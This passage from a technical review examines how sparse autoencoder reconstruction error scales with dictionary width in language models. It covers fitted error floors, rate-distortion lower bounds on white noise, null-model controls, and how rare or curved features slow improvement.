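Gao and colleagues found that wider SAEs were generally more useful. In one test, they looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer to each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language. Wider SAEs generally contained better predictors. Increasing the number of active latents improved the scores only up to a point, then made them worse. In O'Neill and colleagues' results, by contrast, a language model's labels for latents predicted the latents' activity less well as n and k increased, probably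 because the latents of smaller SAEs stood for broader topics that were easier to name.

The most direct recent test is in Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*. They taught four language models facts about invented authors and then tried to make them forget one author at a time by suppressing the latents most specific to that author. Their score, selectivity, is the damage to the model's predictions about the target author divided by the damage to its predictions about the others. A score of 1 means that the intervention is no more harmful to the target than to everyone else. Averaged over all layers, the scores were:

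| Model | 4K latents | 16K latents | 64K latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.17 | 2.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 2.62 | 3.48 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 4.32 | 5.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 4.35 | 6.06 |

The models show no common plateau as dictionaries grow. Reconstruction gets slightly worse with width for GPT-2 Small. For GPT-2 Large, it improves abruptly between 8K and 16K latents and then more slowly. Llama improves more between 32K and 64K than over any earlier doubling. The figure for GPT-2 Medium at 64K is uncertain by ±0.86, so its rise could be small.

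Hatua and colleagues think wider dictionaries help when they separate the latents for the target author from those for everyone else. In GPT-2 Large, the overlap between the two groups fell from 0.90 to 0.47 among the most relevant latents, while in GPT-2 Small it rose to almost 1. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because overlap and selectivity both rose in Llama between 4K and 16K latents.

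The experiment doesn't show whether usefulness follows reconstruction error, because the comparison doesn't hold k fixed and includes no error curves. The SAEs also took little compute to train. All the experiments together took 100 hours on one type of graphics processor and involved 440 SAEs, an average of less than 14 minutes each. Still, the experiment does show that a flattening error curve doesn't imply a flattening benefit on every task.

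### How a fitted floor can mislead

To estimate a floor, researchers train SAEs at several widths with the same k and fit A, a and B to the measured errors. B is the error that the fitted curve approaches at infinite width, so it is always an extrapolation.

At any one k, measuring the error at two widths is not enough to determine both the floor and the exponent. Suppose the error falls from 0.30 to 0.25 when the width quadruples. Both a curve with no floor and an exponent of 0.13 and a curve with a floor of 0.20 and an exponent of 0.50 fit these points. This is a practical problem for Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) analysed 844 of its SAEs, covering every layer of two models, but only two of the widths were available at every layer. They could fit a floor at only six of the 68 layers.

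At the three such layers in the smaller model, the width exponent was between 0.38 and 0.40 when the fitted curve included a floor and between 0.12 and 0.23 when it did not. An exponent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which curve was fitted. Zaher and colleagues note that their exponents without a floor come within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 value of 0.18 at a similar depth and k = 50. But the GPT-4 curve included a floor, and their own exponents with a floor, which come from other layers, are about twice as large.

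If the widest SAEs stop training too early, their errors are too high and the curve bends upwards at the end, which can look like a floor where there is none. Gemma Scope's SAEs with 16,000 latents were trained on 4 billion tokens, those with 524,000 on 8 billion and those with 1 million on 16 billion. Zaher and colleagues assume the narrowest of these were fully trained and use the n^0.65 rule to estimate that the widest needed about 60 billion tokens, roughly four times what they were trained on. By the same rule, the SAEs with 524,000 latents needed about 38 billion tokens and were trained on only a fifth of that.

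Dead latents, which have stopped activating, have a similar effect because they count towards the width but remove no error. Templeton and colleagues found that about 2% of latents were dead in their 1-million-latent SAE, 35% in the 4-million one and 65% in the 34-million one. From the smallest SAE to the largest, the nominal width grew 32 times, but the number of working latents grew only about 11 times. If the error depended only on working latents, a curve plotted against nominal width would understate the exponent by about 30% over that range. Better training can largely prevent dead latents. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures, but only 7% in their largest SAE when they used them, so dead latents alone are unlikely to explain the GPT-4 floor.

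Before fitting, Zaher and colleagues removed points where the error rose with width, since no curve of the assumed form can rise. They also removed points where the improvement sped up with width. Together these filters dropped 19 of 212 points, mostly at the two largest widths. Removing badly trained SAEs is sensible, but the second filter selectively removes evidence against flattening, so it may bias the fit towards a floor.

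A slow power law can look like a constant, even with well-trained SAEs, many widths and clean data. When Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on pure Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions, the error fell with an exponent of only 0.04, against about 0.26 for real GPT-2 activations. At that rate the error has no floor, but halving it takes 25 doublings of the dictionary's width, an increase of about 34 million times.

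Suppose that half of an SAE's error of 0.40 shrinks with an exponent of 0.3 and the other half with an exponent of 0.04. The true error then goes to zero. A curve with a constant can nevertheless pass exactly through the errors at the first three widths, if its width exponent is 0.25 and its floor is 0.133:

| Width, relative to the narrowest SAE | True error, no floor | Fitted curve, floor of 0.133 |
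|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 8 | 0.291 | 0.291 |
| 64 | 0.227 | 0.227 |
| 512 | 0.187 | 0.189 |
| 262,144 | 0.126 | 0.145 |

The true error eventually falls below the supposed floor, but only in a dictionary about 90,000 times as wide as the first. Zaher and colleagues compared a power law plus a constant with a sum of two power laws and two other alternatives. The version with a constant scored best on the Akaike information criterion at five of the six layers. That criterion penalises extra parameters, though, and a second power law has one more than a constant at any given k, so the version with a constant scores better when the two fit about equally well. Zaher and colleagues claim only that the remaining error falls slowly over the widths people can train, not that the floor would remain at infinite width.

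Adding one more width would often not be enough to show which of the two curves in the table fits better, because they differ by about 1% at 512 times the starting width. Anthropic was generally excited by any change to its training setup that consistently lowered the loss by that much, so a slightly better training recipe for the widest SAE could change which curve fits better.

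## The smallest error any sparse dictionary can reach

For a given kind of data, a theorem can prove that no dictionary with n latents and k active can get below a certain error, however it is trained, which a fitted curve can't do. Fletcher, Rangan and colleagues (2006), in *Denoising by Sparse Approximation*, derived such a bound from rate-distortion theory. They were studying noise removal. A dictionary removes noise if it can reconstruct the signal but not the noise added to it, so they had to work out how well a sparse dictionary can reconstruct pure noise.

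### A bound for white noise

The theorem is about white Gaussian data, meaning d independent Gaussian numbers with the same variance. No direction in such data is stronger than any other, and no number helps to predict another. Let J be the number of possible active sets, "n choose k". Then

FVU ≥ c(1 − k/d), where c = J^(−2/(d−k)) · (k/d)^(k/(d−k))

The factor 1 − k/d is the error left by any k fixed directions, since each captures the same share of the variance. The factor c limits how much choosing a different set of directions for each sample can reduce that error.

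The bound holds for every dictionary, even with the best possible active set for each sample and strengths of either sign. It therefore also applies to an SAE, whose encoder may choose a worse set and whose strengths can't be negative. An SAE's error may be well above the bound, since finding the best active set is computationally intractable in general. The bound allows data with any mean, so the offset in an SAE's decoder doesn't change it.

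We can check the bound by hand in two dimensions, using k = 1 and a dictionary of evenly spaced lines through the origin. Each sample is approximated by the nearest point on the nearest line. The FVU is 0.182 with two lines, 0.050 with four and 0.013 with eight, while the corresponding bounds are 0.063, 0.016 and 0.004. The bound is about a third of the true error, but both fall roughly fourfold each time the number of lines doubles.

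Fletcher and colleagues saw a similar pattern in simulations with 4 to 100 dimensions and one or two active directions. The error stayed above the bound and fell with dictionary size about as fast as predicted. Directions picked at random did almost as well as directions placed as far apart as possible, because white noise has no structure to learn.

### Deriving the bound

The proof turns a sparse approximation into a message and then applies the Gaussian limit D = σ²·2^(−2R) to that message.

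Let x be a sample and x̂ its best sparse approximation. The k active directions span a k-dimensional subspace, and x̂ is the point in it closest to x. A sender transmits the active set, which takes at most log₂ J bits, and then the position of x̂ within the subspace, rounded to fit in b bits. The receiver gets the rounded point, x̂_Q.

The error x − x̂ is perpendicular to the subspace, while the rounding error lies inside it. By Pythagoras, their squared lengths add up:

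‖x − x̂_Q‖² = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖x̂ − x̂_Q‖²

The left side is the error of a message with log₂ J + b bits. As a share of the variance, its average can't be less than 2^(−2(log₂ J + b)/d), because no code for Gaussian data does better. A good code can keep the average rounding error down to 2^(−2b/k) or less, since the b bits describe only k numbers and Gaussian data is the hardest to compress for its variance. Subtracting one from the other gives

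FVU ≥ 2^(−2(log₂ J + b)/d) − 2^(−2b/k)

The rounding happens only in the proof, and the inequality holds for any b. The remaining step is to find the b that gives the strongest bound. With d = 2,304, k = 50 and n = 65,536, the active set takes 586 bits, and different precisions give the following:

| Bits per strength | Least total error | Largest rounding error | Bound on FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
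| 1 | 0.682 | 0.250 | 0.432 |
| 3 | 0.642 | 0.016 | 0.627 |
| 7 | 0.569 | less than 0.001 | 0.569 |

All three rows are true, but the middle one is the most informative. Coarse rounding leaves too much rounding error to subtract, and fine rounding makes the message so long that the Gaussian limit becomes weak. In general the best choice is

b = (k/(d−k)) · (log₂ J + (d/2)·log₂(d/k))

which here is 154 bits, or about 3.1 per strength. Substituting it into the inequality gives the theorem.

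The theorem allows exact strengths, which can hold unlimited information, but changing them only moves x̂ within its subspace and can't reduce the error outside it.

A second version of the theorem replaces log₂ J with the entropy of the active set. The two are equal if every active set is equally likely. Otherwise, the entropy is lower and the least possible error is higher. In the example above, an entropy of 400 bits instead of 586 would raise the bound from 0.63 to 0.70. On white noise, a wide dictionary therefore loses much of the benefit of its width if it keeps using the same few combinations.

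### The bound at the size of Gemma 2 2B

The dimensions in that example are those of Gemma 2 2B, which has d = 2,304. With k = 50, the bound falls slowly as the dictionary widens:

| Dictionary width | Least possible FVU on white noise |
|---|---|
| 65,536 | 0.63 |
| 1 million (2^20) | 0.55 |
| 16.8 million (2^24) | 0.49 |
| 6 × 10²² | 0.10 |

For widths n much larger than k, the bound is proportional to n^(−2k/(d−k)), which here is n^(−0.044). Each doubling of the width lowers the bound by 3%, so halving the bound takes between 22 and 23 doublings.

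The GPT-4 fit implies an exponent of about 0.18 at k = 50, four times as large as the bound's. That exponent leaves out the apparent floor, but even with the floor included, the fitted error falls by 21% between 65,536 and 1 million latents, while the bound falls by 12%. OpenAI hasn't published d for GPT-4. If it is larger than 2,304, the bound for GPT-4 falls even more slowly.

None of this contradicts the theorem, because activations aren't white noise. Some directions carry far more variance than others, and many activations share features that a dictionary can learn. Leaving aside the strongest component, the uneven variance in GPT-2 lets 64 fixed principal components reduce the FVU to 0.54. On white noise with the same 768 dimensions, 64 fixed directions would leave an FVU of 0.92.

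Real activations also differ from white noise in that widening the dictionary reduces error much more per bit than increasing k does. Starting from n = 65,536 and k = 50, doubling k lowers the white-noise bound to 0.42 and adds about 620 bits to the message in the proof. Widening the dictionary to n = 16.8 million instead adds about 410 bits, and per bit the two changes reduce the bound by nearly the same proportion. In the GPT-4 fit, with the same changes and bit counts, widening the dictionary removes about five times as much error per bit as doubling k. This suggests that wider dictionaries contain specific patterns that recur in real activations but not in white noise.

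### Slow gains without a permanent floor

With k and d fixed, J grows without limit as the dictionary widens, so c goes to zero. Fletcher and colleagues note this and add that c falls slowly when k is a small fraction of d. Coding theory therefore predicts that error will fall slowly as the dictionary widens, and it gives no reason to expect a permanent floor on the error at fixed k.

As the dictionary widens, the smallest possible error goes to zero for every kind of activation, because a wide enough dictionary can act as a lookup table even with k = 1. Gao and colleagues note that their TopK SAEs would be optimal in the limit of infinite width even before training, so this kind of encoder can reach the limit.

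Zaher and colleagues describe the fitted constant as "variance no dictionary can capture at a given L₀". Taken literally, this is false, but their more cautious claim of a slow decline is consistent with the theorem.

Jeong and Kim (2009), in *Sparse Linear Representation*, proved that the best dictionaries get near the bound if they are exponentially large, meaning that n = 2^(Rd) for some fixed R above zero as d grows. For a fixed k, the best error then approaches n^(−2k/d), even for the vectors that are hardest to represent.

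Their greedy method finds the direction that best matches the vector, subtracts that part, and repeats with the same dictionary on what is left. If each step leaves a fraction D of the squared error, k steps leave D^k. The search takes time proportional to n at each step and never compares whole active sets. With such a large dictionary, every vector has an accurate sparse representation as long as k also grows, however slowly. Sparse reconstruction alone would then not be evidence that the data has any structure.

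SAEs are far from this regime. For d = 2,304, k = 50 and n = 65,536, the limiting formula gives an error of 0.618, slightly below the exact lower bound of 0.627, so no SAE of this size could reach it. The formula is only a guide to how the error behaves in the limit.

### How wide a universal dictionary must be

Akçakaya and Tarokh (2007) reached a similar bound in *Performance Bounds on Sparse Representations Using Redundant Frames* by measuring areas on a sphere instead of counting bits. They worked with complex numbers, but the idea is easiest to see with real numbers in three dimensions.

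In three dimensions, any two directions span a plane. The points on the unit sphere within ε of that plane form a band that covers a fraction ε of the surface. Five directions give ten planes, whose bands together cover at most 10ε of the surface. If ε is less than 0.1, some vectors lie outside every band. The worst squared error with n = 5 and k = 2 is therefore at least 0.01, whichever five directions one picks. In higher dimensions, each subspace covers a much smaller fraction of the sphere, so covering the whole sphere takes many more subspaces.

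For long signals, the formula in Akçakaya and Tarokh has the same form as c(1 − k/d), apart from a small correction. Its exponent on J is half as large because each complex number counts as two real ones. Two quite different arguments therefore lead to nearly the same formula, which is some reassurance that the slow decline isn't a quirk of the coding proof.

Mulayoff and Michaeli (2018), in *On the Minimal Overcompleteness Allowing Universal Sparse Representation*, turned the question round. They fixed the error and asked how wide a dictionary must be to represent every vector that accurately. Apart from factors that grow more slowly, the answer is

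n ≈ d · (1/√FVU)^(d/k − 1)

The ratio d/k is in the exponent, so the required width depends far more on sparsity than on accuracy. Their theorems give a width that is certainly necessary and a larger one that is certainly sufficient. For an FVU of 0.1 in 2,304 dimensions, these are roughly:

| Active latents, k | Necessary width | Sufficient width |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 × 10²² | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| 100 | 5 × 10¹¹ | 1 × 10¹⁷ |
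| 200 | 3 million | 75 billion |

At k = 50, the necessary width agrees with the one at which the bound of Fletcher and colleagues reaches 0.1.

Mulayoff and Michaeli study these widths partly because a dictionary large enough to represent every vector accurately can't be used to tell which vectors are typical. The same applies to SAEs, since an SAE that large would reconstruct activations equally well if they had no structure. At k = 50, no SAE is close to that size, so low error is good evidence that activations have some structure. At k = 200, the necessary width is only about 3 million, and some existing SAEs are wider. The necessary and sufficient widths are too far apart to determine whether such an SAE could be close to universal, but low error is weaker evidence of structure at this k.

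### Noise within real activations

Although the theorem is about white noise, it can also limit the error on real activations if they contain some. Suppose that a share w of an activation's variance is white Gaussian noise, independent of the rest. For any fixed value of the rest, the activation is white Gaussian data around some mean, and the theorem allows any mean. Whatever the structured part looks like,

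FVU ≥ w · c(1 − k/d)

If w is 0.2, then with Gemma's dimensions and k = 50, the noise alone leaves an FVU of at least 0.125 at 65,536 latents and at least 0.111 at 1 million. Error that falls this slowly could be mistaken for a constant. This supports Gao and colleagues' guess about unstructured noise, but it doesn't establish that the noise exists.

Measured errors also limit how much of the variance can be white noise. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. With an average of 160 active latents, the FVU was 0.148. The white-noise bound for that width and k is 0.264, so white noise can make up at most about 56% of the variance. This calculation treats the number of active latents as fixed at 160, but in these SAEs it varies from token to token. The limit is also loose, and most of the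 apparent floor could still be noise.

### Gaussian data with the same covariance

A sparse dictionary can beat a bound for white noise just because activations vary more in some directions than in others. A fairer null model, meaning artificial data without the structure of interest, is Gaussian data with the same covariance as the activations. It matches their variance in each direction but contains no features.

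Once a rotation has made the components of such data independent, reverse water-filling gives the least error. Each component whose variance σᵢ² is above a level θ gets ½·log₂(σᵢ²/θ) bits and has an error of θ. The number of bits available determines θ.

The derivation for white noise carries over with one change. The reverse water-filling error for log₂ J + b bits replaces the white-noise error in the first term, and the rounding term stays as it was. As an illustration, suppose that Gemma's 2,304 components had variances proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With k = 50, the least possible errors would be:

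| Dictionary width | White noise | Variances falling as 1/i |
|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| 1 million | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Exponent between them | 0.044 | 0.051 |

Uneven variance makes the bound about three times lower but hardly changes how fast it falls. If that were also true of the best dictionaries for real covariances, uneven variance could explain much of an SAE's accuracy but not an exponent of 0.18. The example doesn't prove this, because the variances are invented and the true error may fall at a different rate from the lower bound.

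The experiments by Korznikov and colleagues test something close to this. They kept the real activations but gave the SAE random decoder directions and trained only the rest of it. In one version all directions were equally likely, and in another they drew the directions from a Gaussian with the activations' covariance. They also tried decoders that could move during training but had to stay within a minimum cosine similarity of their random starting directions. With 160 active latents on average at layer 12, the results were:

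| Decoder directions | FVU |
|---|---|
| Random, all directions equally likely | 0.57 |
| Random, with the activations' covariance | 0.43 |
| Trained, cosine with the start at least 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Trained, cosine with the start at least 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Trained, cosine with the start at least 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Fully trained | 0.15 |

Matching the covariance accounts for about a third of the improvement from random to fully trained directions. The rest must come from something else the decoder learns. On white noise, by contrast, random directions were already close to the best available.

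Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how well the constrained decoders do, and they suspect that SAEs reach most of their accuracy with directions that are still nearly random. But a direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that start, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The constrained decoders could therefore learn a good deal about the activations, and the table shows their error rising steadily as the constraint tightens.

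The trained and constrained SAEs differ less clearly on other measures. In the main comparison, trained SAEs scored 0.90 on automatic interpretability and 0.72 on targeted edits to the model's knowledge, while the best baseline scores were 0.87 and 0.73. Across two language models, the fully trained SAEs had significantly lower reconstruction error in all 30 comparisons, but did significantly better on editing in only 20 and on finding single latents that predict a concept in 21. Reconstruction error is the most sensitive of these measures to what the decoder has learned, but it doesn't measure whether the latents match the model's own features.

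### SAEs trained on noise and on sparse data

Gao and colleagues measured a width exponent of 0.04 on white noise, about half the bound's exponent of 0.087 for their 768 dimensions and k = 32. This is consistent with the bound, because a trained SAE's error can stay above it and fall more slowly, but it means that SAEs gain less from extra width than the best dictionaries could.

This is probably partly because the encoder picks all k latents at once. On white noise, the chosen latents all point slightly towards the same activation, so they partly repeat one another. Jeong and Kim's greedy method avoids this by choosing each direction to fit what the earlier ones missed. Real SAEs may improve slowly partly for the same reason, in which case a better encoder would make them improve faster.

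The opposite extreme from noise is data that is a sparse sum of directions. A dictionary containing those directions could reconstruct the data perfectly, so any remaining error comes from the SAE or its training. Korznikov and colleagues generated such data in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with 20 active on average. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and set k to 20.

When all directions were equally common, three of the four types of SAE left an FVU of about 0.33 and found almost none of the true directions. One of these, BatchTopK, which picks the largest strengths across a whole batch of samples, matched only three true directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Ordinary TopK recovered 99.9% of the true directions, so the task was possible. When some directions were much rarer than others, all four types left an FVU of about 0.29, and even TopK found only 43% of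 the directions.

The white-noise bound at this size is 0.027, so the three unsuccessful SAEs had about 12 times the error that the theorem allows even on data with no structure. Someone who saw only their reconstruction error might have concluded that no sparse dictionary could represent a third of the variance. The simulation is simpler than a language model because its directions are active independently, but it shows that a large error can come entirely from the method.

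### Untrained networks and shuffled activations

Some controls keep the real input and remove what the network learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compares SAEs trained on ordinary language models with SAEs trained on models with random weights. Latents from the two groups got surprisingly similar scores for how well an automatically written label predicts their activity.

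An untrained network's activations still depend on the text, so they aren't just noise. Text has plenty of sparse structure, such as words that appear only now and then. The paper considers two explanations. A random network may mostly preserve superposition already present in its input, or it may add more. In either case, an SAE can find recurring patterns that the network didn't learn. Untrained networks are therefore good for testing whether an SAE reveals learned computation, but poor for testing whether activations have any structure an SAE can use.

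*What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) adds a control that removes a different kind of structure. It studies a network that analyses jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. The study trained SAEs on an untrained copy of the network and, as the added control, on shuffled activations. The shuffling permutes each of the 128 coordinates separately across particles, so each coordinate keeps the same set of values, but all relations between coordinates disappear, including their correlations. Standard measures of SAE quality didn't separate the trained network from either control.

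Gaussian data with matched covariance keeps the correlations and discards the shape of each coordinate's distribution, and the shuffled data does almost the reverse. If each coordinate is usually near zero and occasionally large, shuffled activations can still be easy to represent sparsely. Good reconstruction could then come from individual neurons rather than from features spread across many of them. The study therefore relies on further tests of each latent, including whether it has a causal effect, matches a known physical quantity and reappears when the SAE is trained from a different random start.

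Measuring how much of a scaling curve comes from covariance alone would require training SAEs of several widths on Gaussian data with the same covariance as the activations. Korznikov and colleagues used only one width for each language model, and the noise in the experiment by Gao and colleagues had equal variance in every direction. If SAEs trained on the matched data had an exponent near 0.18, how fast error falls with width would be no evidence of learned features. An exponent closer to 0.04 would mean that the faster improvement on real activations depends on structure that covariance doesn't capture.

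## How rare and curved features slow the improvement

SAEs improve with width faster on real activations than on noise, but still slowly. One possible reason is that most features are so rare that learning one more hardly lowers the average error. Another is that some features are curved, so each takes up many latents.

### Rare features

Suppose each feature is a single direction that is either on or off, and all features are equally strong and perpendicular to each other. An SAE then needs one latent per feature. Leaving a feature out adds error in proportion to how often it is on, so the best dictionary of width n contains the n most common features.

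Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, get a scaling law from this by assuming that frequency falls as a power of rank. If pᵢ is the fraction of tokens on which the i-th commonest feature is on,

pᵢ ∝ i^(−(1+α))

The remaining error is the sum of all the frequencies beyond rank n, and this sum is roughly proportional to n^(−α). Summing lowers the decay exponent by one, so the error can fall slowly even when the frequencies fall steeply.

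If α = 0.16, which matches the removable part of the GPT-4 error at k = 32, the millionth feature is about 9 million times as rare as the most common one. The first million features account for 90% of the error, and the next 15.8 million for less than 4%. Halving the remaining error always requires 76 times as many latents.

In the model, the error has no floor, because a wide enough dictionary includes every feature. But an SAE also needs examples of each feature to learn it. With α = 0.16, the number of training tokens would have to grow slightly faster than the width to keep the rarest feature in the dictionary appearing the same number of times during training. Under the n^0.65 rule that Gao and colleagues measured, when the dictionary is 16 times as wide, its rarest feature appears only a quarter as many times. If that continues, the widest SAEs will fail to learn some of the features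 they have room for, and their error will level off for lack of data.

The power law is an assumption, because nobody can directly observe how often a network's true features occur. Word frequencies follow a power law, and concept frequencies in natural data tend to as well, which is why *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data, uses one by default.

### Do wider dictionaries keep the common features?

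If SAEs learn the most common features first, a wider dictionary should contain the features of a narrower one and add rarer ones. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a version of this. It assumes that activations are sparse sums of directions, that k is set correctly, that no feature always occurs together with another, and that the SAE's error is within a constant factor of the best possible. Under these assumptions, the SAE recovers every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features beyond rank n.

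For power-law frequencies, the theorem guarantees a number of features of order n^(α/(1+α)). With α = 0.16 and 131,072 latents, that expression is about 5, so the guarantee is very weak when the tail is this heavy. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that produce text embeddings. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every one of the five larger SAEs, and more common features were more likely to persist. A match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees but is far higher than chance would produce in thousands of dimensions.

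The larger SAEs contained about as many broad features as the smaller ones, plus a longer tail of narrow ones. By contrast, clusters found by k-means, a standard method that assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, got smaller as their number grew. This difference suggests that the SAEs did not use their extra latents mainly to divide the same regions more finely.

Some latents did split. As the SAEs widened, the latent for text beginning with "a" became a worse match for that property, then improved again at the largest widths. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs had as many active latents as the largest. Some feature splitting may therefore come from setting k too low rather than from widening the dictionary. These results come from embeddings of whole texts, and activations inside a language model may behave differently.

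### How quickly the frequencies fall

Michaud and colleagues tried to estimate α from two Gemma Scope SAEs. They ranked the latents by how often they were active and measured the slope of frequency against rank on logarithmic axes, between ranks 100 and 10,000. The slope was −0.74 for the SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 for the one with 32,000. They concluded that α would be about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent corresponded to one feature.

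That doesn't follow from their own model, in which the slope is −(1+α). Read literally, the measured slopes give an α of −0.26 and −0.43. A negative α means that frequencies fall more slowly than 1/i, so their sum grows without limit unless the number of features is finite. With M features, a slope of −0.57 leaves a share 1 − (n/M)^0.43 of the error at width n. Each doubling of the width would then remove a larger percentage of the remaining error than the last, but in measured curves it removes a smaller one.

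The frequencies of latents are therefore probably a poor guide to α. A latent may stand for a mixture of features or for part of one, and frequency ignores strength, although a strong feature adds more squared error than a weak one. Ranking latents by average squared strength, as Peter and Søgaard did, comes closer to what the model needs. Other estimates vary widely:

| Basis of the estimate | Slope | Implied α |
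|---|---|---|
| Latent frequencies, Gemma Scope | −0.57 to −0.74 | −0.43 to −0.26 |
| Average squared strengths, Gemma 2 2B | −1.03 to −1.27 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| Latent frequencies, vision model | −1.20 to −2.32 | 0.20 to 1.32 |
| Scaling laws of language models | – | 0.07 to 0.34 |

The vision figures come from *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026), which counts the images in which each latent is active. Its seven datasets cover narrow subjects such as birds, cars and food, so the slopes may depend on the choice of images. The last row assumes that the features are the same units that make language models better as larger models acquire more of them. Michaud and colleagues call this idea highly speculative.

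### When latents accumulate on curved features

Some features take more than one direction to represent. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that colours in the language model Llama 3.1 8B lie on a curved surface that encodes hue and lightness. Temperatures, ages and dates also form smooth shapes. Moving an activation along such a shape changed the model's output gradually, so the model apparently uses the shape.

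A feature manifold is a feature whose values fill a curve or surface. An SAE can tile the manifold by using different latents for different regions, and more latents usually give a closer fit. Adding another latent to a common manifold may therefore lower the loss more than using it to learn a rare feature.

Michaud and colleagues treat this as a problem of dividing up the dictionary. If feature i gets nᵢ latents and has loss Lᵢ(nᵢ) when it is present, the SAE has to minimise

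p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …, where n₁ + n₂ + … = n

The losses can be added like this only if each latent serves a single feature and different features lie in perpendicular subspaces. Superposition violates the second condition. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge this but make the assumption for simplicity.

Suppose that tiling lowers each feature's loss as nᵢ^(−β). At the best division, moving a latent from one feature to another gains nothing, so the marginal gain β·pᵢ·nᵢ^(−β−1) is the same for every feature. It follows that

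nᵢ ∝ i^(−γ), where γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

If β is larger than α, then γ is below 1 and the latents spread out over the tail of rare features. The number of features found grows in proportion to n, and the error falls as n^(−α), as it would without manifolds.

If β is smaller than α, the most common manifolds take up a fixed share of the dictionary no matter how wide it gets. The number of features found grows only as n^((1+β)/(1+α)), and the error falls as n^(−β). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the most common feature alone takes up about a third of all latents. A dictionary of 1 million latents finds about 7,500 features, and one of 100 million finds about 190,000. The error goes to zero as the dictionary widens, whether β is smaller or larger than α.

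*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) introduced this mathematics to describe how a neural network divides its capacity among many separate tasks. In its model of natural data, α is 1 and the tasks have four dimensions, which gives β = 1 for a ReLU network. This puts the model on the boundary between the two cases.

Michaud and colleagues also simulated a milder case, in which only the most common feature is a manifold and α is 0.5. When β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Balancing the marginal gains with β = 0.05 gives nearly the same result, with about 97 million latents going to the manifold and 2.9 million to other features.

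In this example, all the missing features together account for less than 0.1% of the original loss, while 40% of the manifold's own loss remains. If low error is the only goal, it is better for the SAE to keep tiling the manifold. An error curve therefore can't show how many rare features a dictionary has missed.

### Experiments with circles and spheres

Michaud and colleagues tested how many latents a manifold can absorb by training ReLU SAEs on points from a circle, with an L1 penalty of 0.1 times the total strength. The loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. On spheres with more dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. For spheres of six to eight dimensions, the slope between 100 and 10,000 latents gave a β of about 0.05.

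The figure of 0.05 is too low to compare with an α of 0.5 because it describes the total loss, including the penalty. Four latents pointing right, left, up and down already reconstruct every point on a circle exactly. Adding more only lowers the penalty, because a point close to a latent's direction needs less total strength. With exact reconstruction, the average penalty is 0.127 for four latents, 0.105 for eight and 0.101 for 24, and it approaches 0.1. Because most of the total is constant, a slope fitted to it understates how fast the part above 0.1 falls, and only that part affects how the SAE should divide its latents.

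When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. The same happened with JumpReLU SAEs. The distance represents how strong a feature is. Michaud and colleagues consider this result the best argument that manifolds do little harm, since real features also vary in strength, but they leave the question open.

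The argument may not apply to TopK SAEs, which were not tested. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent activates when its score passes a fixed threshold, so it covers a wider region when the feature is strong than when it is weak. Tiles that fit together at one strength will overlap or leave gaps at another. TopK instead keeps the latents with the highest scores. If the encoder has no offsets, making an activation stronger multiplies every score by the same factor, which leaves their ranking unchanged. TopK SAEs might therefore be able to tile a manifold at every strength at once. The GPT-4 scaling law comes from TopK SAEs, so this would be worth testing.

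Evidence from real models doesn't fit quick saturation well. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving until the number of latents was much larger than the number of dimensions the manifold needs. On the manifold of years, some latents responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

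Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution. The latents overlap, and no small group of them represents the whole manifold. They don't estimate β or count the rare features that the SAEs missed. Their results also suggest that the allocation model is too simple, because it assigns each latent to a single feature, while the latents often mix several roles.

If many latents tiled one small manifold, neighbouring latents would point in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues found few such neighbours in Gemma Scope SAEs. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the SAE they examined more closely, all of those neighbours were dead. Close neighbours were more common in an SAE trained on a vision model, though these may just be duplicates.

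This test can rule out dense tiling of circles and other simple shapes, but it is weak for manifolds with more dimensions. Ten thousand directions spread over a sphere in eight dimensions have nearest neighbours at a cosine of only about 0.9. High-dimensional manifolds could also absorb the most latents.

### What curvature does to the error

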